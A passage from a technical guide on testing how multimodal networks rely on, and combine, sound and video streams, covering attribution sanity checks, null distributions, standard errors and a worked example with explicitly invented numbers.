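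A disconnected stream must have an effect of exactly zero. A connected but irrelevant stream may have a small effect, because training also fits noise. That effect is a baseline for comparing the real streams.

If a recording is duplicated, the trained network may add half of the evidence from each copy, work with either copy alone, or use only one. We therefore can't predict the effect of replacing one copy, but replacing both should have a clear effect if the network relies on sound.

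When the interaction between whole streams is measured in log-odds, it is zero by algebra for the additive twin, so testing a method on the twin checks only the code. The test is more informative for methods that estimate interactions from random samples, or that measure them in probabilities or accuracy. If the twin is as accurate as the original network, the task doesn't seem to need an interaction.

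To build the XOR twin, the engineer could add a short tone to half of the recordings and a coloured dot to half of the videos, independently, and label a sample 1 if it contains exactly one of them. The twin has to get all four combinations right before it can serve as a control. If it can't learn the rule, the original network may lack an interaction because of a limit in the design or the training.

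Some claims allow a more specific control. The brain responds to a sound after hearing it, so Alavi and Williamson compared decoders limited to delays after the sound with decoders limited to delays before it. On their main dataset, the EEG contributed 22.4 points with the later delays and 9.7 with the earlier ones. On a public dataset from KU Leuven, in the strictest test, it contributed almost as much with the earlier delays (30.8 points) as with the later ones (31.2). Alavi and Williamson therefore did not count that result as brain decoding, despite an accuracy of 81.5%.

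### Randomised weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests of whether an attribution map depends on what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on randomly permuted labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

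Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, barely changed when the weights were randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

After randomisation, the maps from integrated gradients and input times gradient still showed the outline of the object, and the ranking of absolute scores stayed similar, but the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's shape remains visible whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues presented the tests as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

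Later work found that the outcome also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. Guided backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on such tasks, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that some results depend on how the experimenter draws the random weights.

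Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the usual measure of similarity between maps is close to zero when the maps are uncorrelated, so a method that produces pure noise scores very well on these checks. Running the method twice on the same network would catch this, because the two maps should agree.

The other problem is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to part of the input, later layers can't either, so a correct method should give that part no credit before or after the randomisation. Binder and colleagues also found that a network with connections that skip layers kept much of its output pattern when they randomised one layer. In that case, a faithful explanation should stay similar to the original.

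For a network with several input streams, an untrained copy is a useful check on the percentage attributed to each stream. If sound also gets about 50% in the untrained copy, an even split in the trained network is not evidence that it uses the streams equally. But an untrained copy can't be used as a zero baseline for interactions, because random weights in a nonlinear network usually produce some.

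### The input-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether attribution scores change when the network's behaviour does not. They added a constant m to every input and made a second network that corrects for it in the first layer. If a first-layer unit computes wx + b, the second network changes b to b − wm, so its output for x + m is the same as the original network's output for x.

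Plain gradients stayed the same, but input times gradient changed. Suppose a detector outputs 2x, where x is the strength of a knock. For a knock of strength 1, input times gradient is 2. If the engineer stores the strength as x − 1 and adjusts the network to give the same output, the same knock is stored as 0, so input times gradient is 0.

Integrated gradients changed in the same way when the reference was zero, but not when it was a black image, because the value for black shifted along with the other pixel values. Kindermans and colleagues still made the black-image version fail by adding a chequered pattern instead of a constant brightness.

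A failure doesn't always mean that the method is wrong. In the knock example, zero originally meant silence, but after the shift it means a full knock. Both scores are correct, but the first compares the input with silence and the second compares it with a full knock. The test is therefore best at catching an unnoticed change in what the reference means, for example after someone rescales the sound files. Using real recordings as replacements avoids the problem, as long as they go through the same processing as the original.

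### Uncertainty and the smallest detectable effect

For reliance, shuffling a stream many times gives a null distribution, which is the range of results to expect if the stream's content doesn't matter. Alavi and Williamson calculate

p = (number of shuffled runs at least as accurate as the real one + 1) / (number of shuffled runs + 1)

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If even one shuffled run matched the real one, the p-value would rise to 0.095, so more shuffles are worthwhile when they take little compute.

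An interaction needs a different null distribution. Let dᵢ be the interaction for sample i, averaged over the replacements. If there is no interaction on average, and positive and negative values of the same size are equally likely, flipping the signs of the dᵢ at random should make little difference to their mean. The engineer can do this 10,000 times, calculate the mean each time, and count how often it is at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

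This doesn't work for averages of absolute values, which are positive even when the estimates contain only noise. For those averages, the engineer can get the null distribution by measuring the additive twin with the same sampling procedure.

The interval has to reflect every source of variation that the claim covers. If k replacement machines serve all n test machines, the standard error of the mean interaction is approximately

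SE = √(s²/n + t²/k)

where s is the standard deviation between test machines and t the standard deviation between replacement machines. The 95% interval is the estimate ± 1.96 SE. The smallest effect that the test would detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% level, is about 2.8 SE. Without that figure, a small estimate could mean either a small interaction or a small test.

Measuring how much results vary between training runs requires retraining the network several times. In *RiVaT-Fuse*, Xu, Liu and Liang (2026) combined retinal photographs with patient records to grade diabetic eye disease. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole patients, which is right when one patient contributes several photographs. When they removed the part of the network that multiplies photograph features by record features and retrained the network, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 85.9%, a difference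 of eight photographs out of 742. But they acknowledge relying mainly on one training seed, so retraining alone might explain the difference.

Recent studies cover different parts of the procedure:

| Study | Checks reported | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Alavi and Williamson | Single and joint shuffles, unseen listeners, delays before the sound | The main results give no separate interaction |
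| Xu and colleagues | Intervals over patients, two reference groups, retrained variants | Mainly one training seed |
| Choi and colleagues | Repeatability across replacements and test periods | One trained network per architecture and dataset |
| Swift and colleagues | Five seeds, three references, additive and XOR checks | The additive check couldn't reveal the double counting |

### A worked test of the fault detector

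All the numbers in this example are invented. The detector takes a sound recording and a video. As stated earlier, the claim is that the average interaction is at least 0.5 in log-odds on machines with both a knock and a crack. The engineer tests 200 such machines and takes a replacement recording and video from each of 50 healthy ones.

| Original streams | Average log-odds of a fault |
|---|---|
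| Neither | −2.0 |
| Sound only | −0.6 |
| Video only | −0.4 |
| Both | 2.6 |

Replacing the sound lowers the output by 3.0, replacing the video lowers it by 3.2, and replacing both lowers it by 4.6. The detector relies on each stream when the other is present. The interaction is 2.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 2.0 = 1.6.

The standard deviation is 2.0 between test machines and 0.5 between replacement machines, so the standard error is √(4/200 + 0.25/50) = 0.16 and the smallest detectable effect is 0.44. The 95% interval runs from 1.29 to 1.91, which is above 0.5, so the result supports the claim for this detector.

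The Shapley value is 2.2 for sound and 2.4 for video. To check the sound scores, the engineer edits the knock out of every recording. The engineer decides in advance that the scores must at least halve the typical error of predicting the same drop for every machine. That error is 1.5, so the scores pass if their error is 0.75 or less. Predicting each machine's drop from its Shapley value gives an error of 0.9, which fails. Adding half of the machine's interaction to that value lowers the error to 0.4, which passes.

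An even split between the streams means little. Feature scores give sound a share of 49%, but they also give it between 46% and 54% in ten untrained copies of the network. The choice of reference affects the size of the interaction but not the conclusion. The interaction is 1.5 with replacements from another factory and 2.9 with silence and a black video.

Retraining the detector four times gives interactions of 1.4, 1.8, 0.1 and 1.6. Over all five networks, including the original, the mean is 1.3, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.15. The interval extends below the required 0.5, so the engineer can't yet claim that the design generally learns a large enough interaction.

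The network with an interaction of 0.1 also shows why the number of machines matters. If its values vary as much as the first network's, 200 machines give an interval from −0.21 to 0.41, which excludes 0.5. With only 20 machines, the smallest detectable effect would be 1.27 and the interval would run from −0.79 to 0.99, so the same estimate could not rule out 0.5.

Finally, the engineer measures accuracy on 400 machines, half of them healthy. The detector classifies 94.0% correctly, its closest additive approximation (EMAP) 93.5%, and the additive twin 93.0%. The interval for the detector's advantage over the twin runs from −1 to +3 percentage points, which includes zero. So although the detector's output depends on the combination of sound and video, there is no good evidence that its accuracy does.

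### Which conclusions the results permit

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| No effect from single or joint replacement, with narrow intervals | The network doesn't noticeably rely on these streams for these inputs and replacements |
| Little effect from single replacement, a large effect from joint replacement | The network relies on at least one of the streams, and either may be enough |
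| Only one stream has an effect, whether or not the other is present | The network relies on that stream, with no evidence of reliance on the other |
| Both streams have effects, and the interval for the interaction lies within the limits set in advance | The network relies on both and is close to additive on this scale |
| The interaction exceeds the threshold, but additive versions are equally accurate | The output depends on the combination, but the accuracy doesn't seem to |
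| The interaction exceeds the threshold, and additive versions are clearly less accurate | The combination probably contributes to accuracy on this dataset |
| The estimated interaction is small, but the interval is wide | The test can't decide |
| The sign changes with the reference or output scale | The conclusion holds only for the stated reference and scale |
| The result appears in some training runs but not others | The conclusion applies to individual networks, not to the design |
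| The scores don't predict the effect of new replacements | The scores can't support a claim about reliance, though the measured effects of replacement still can |
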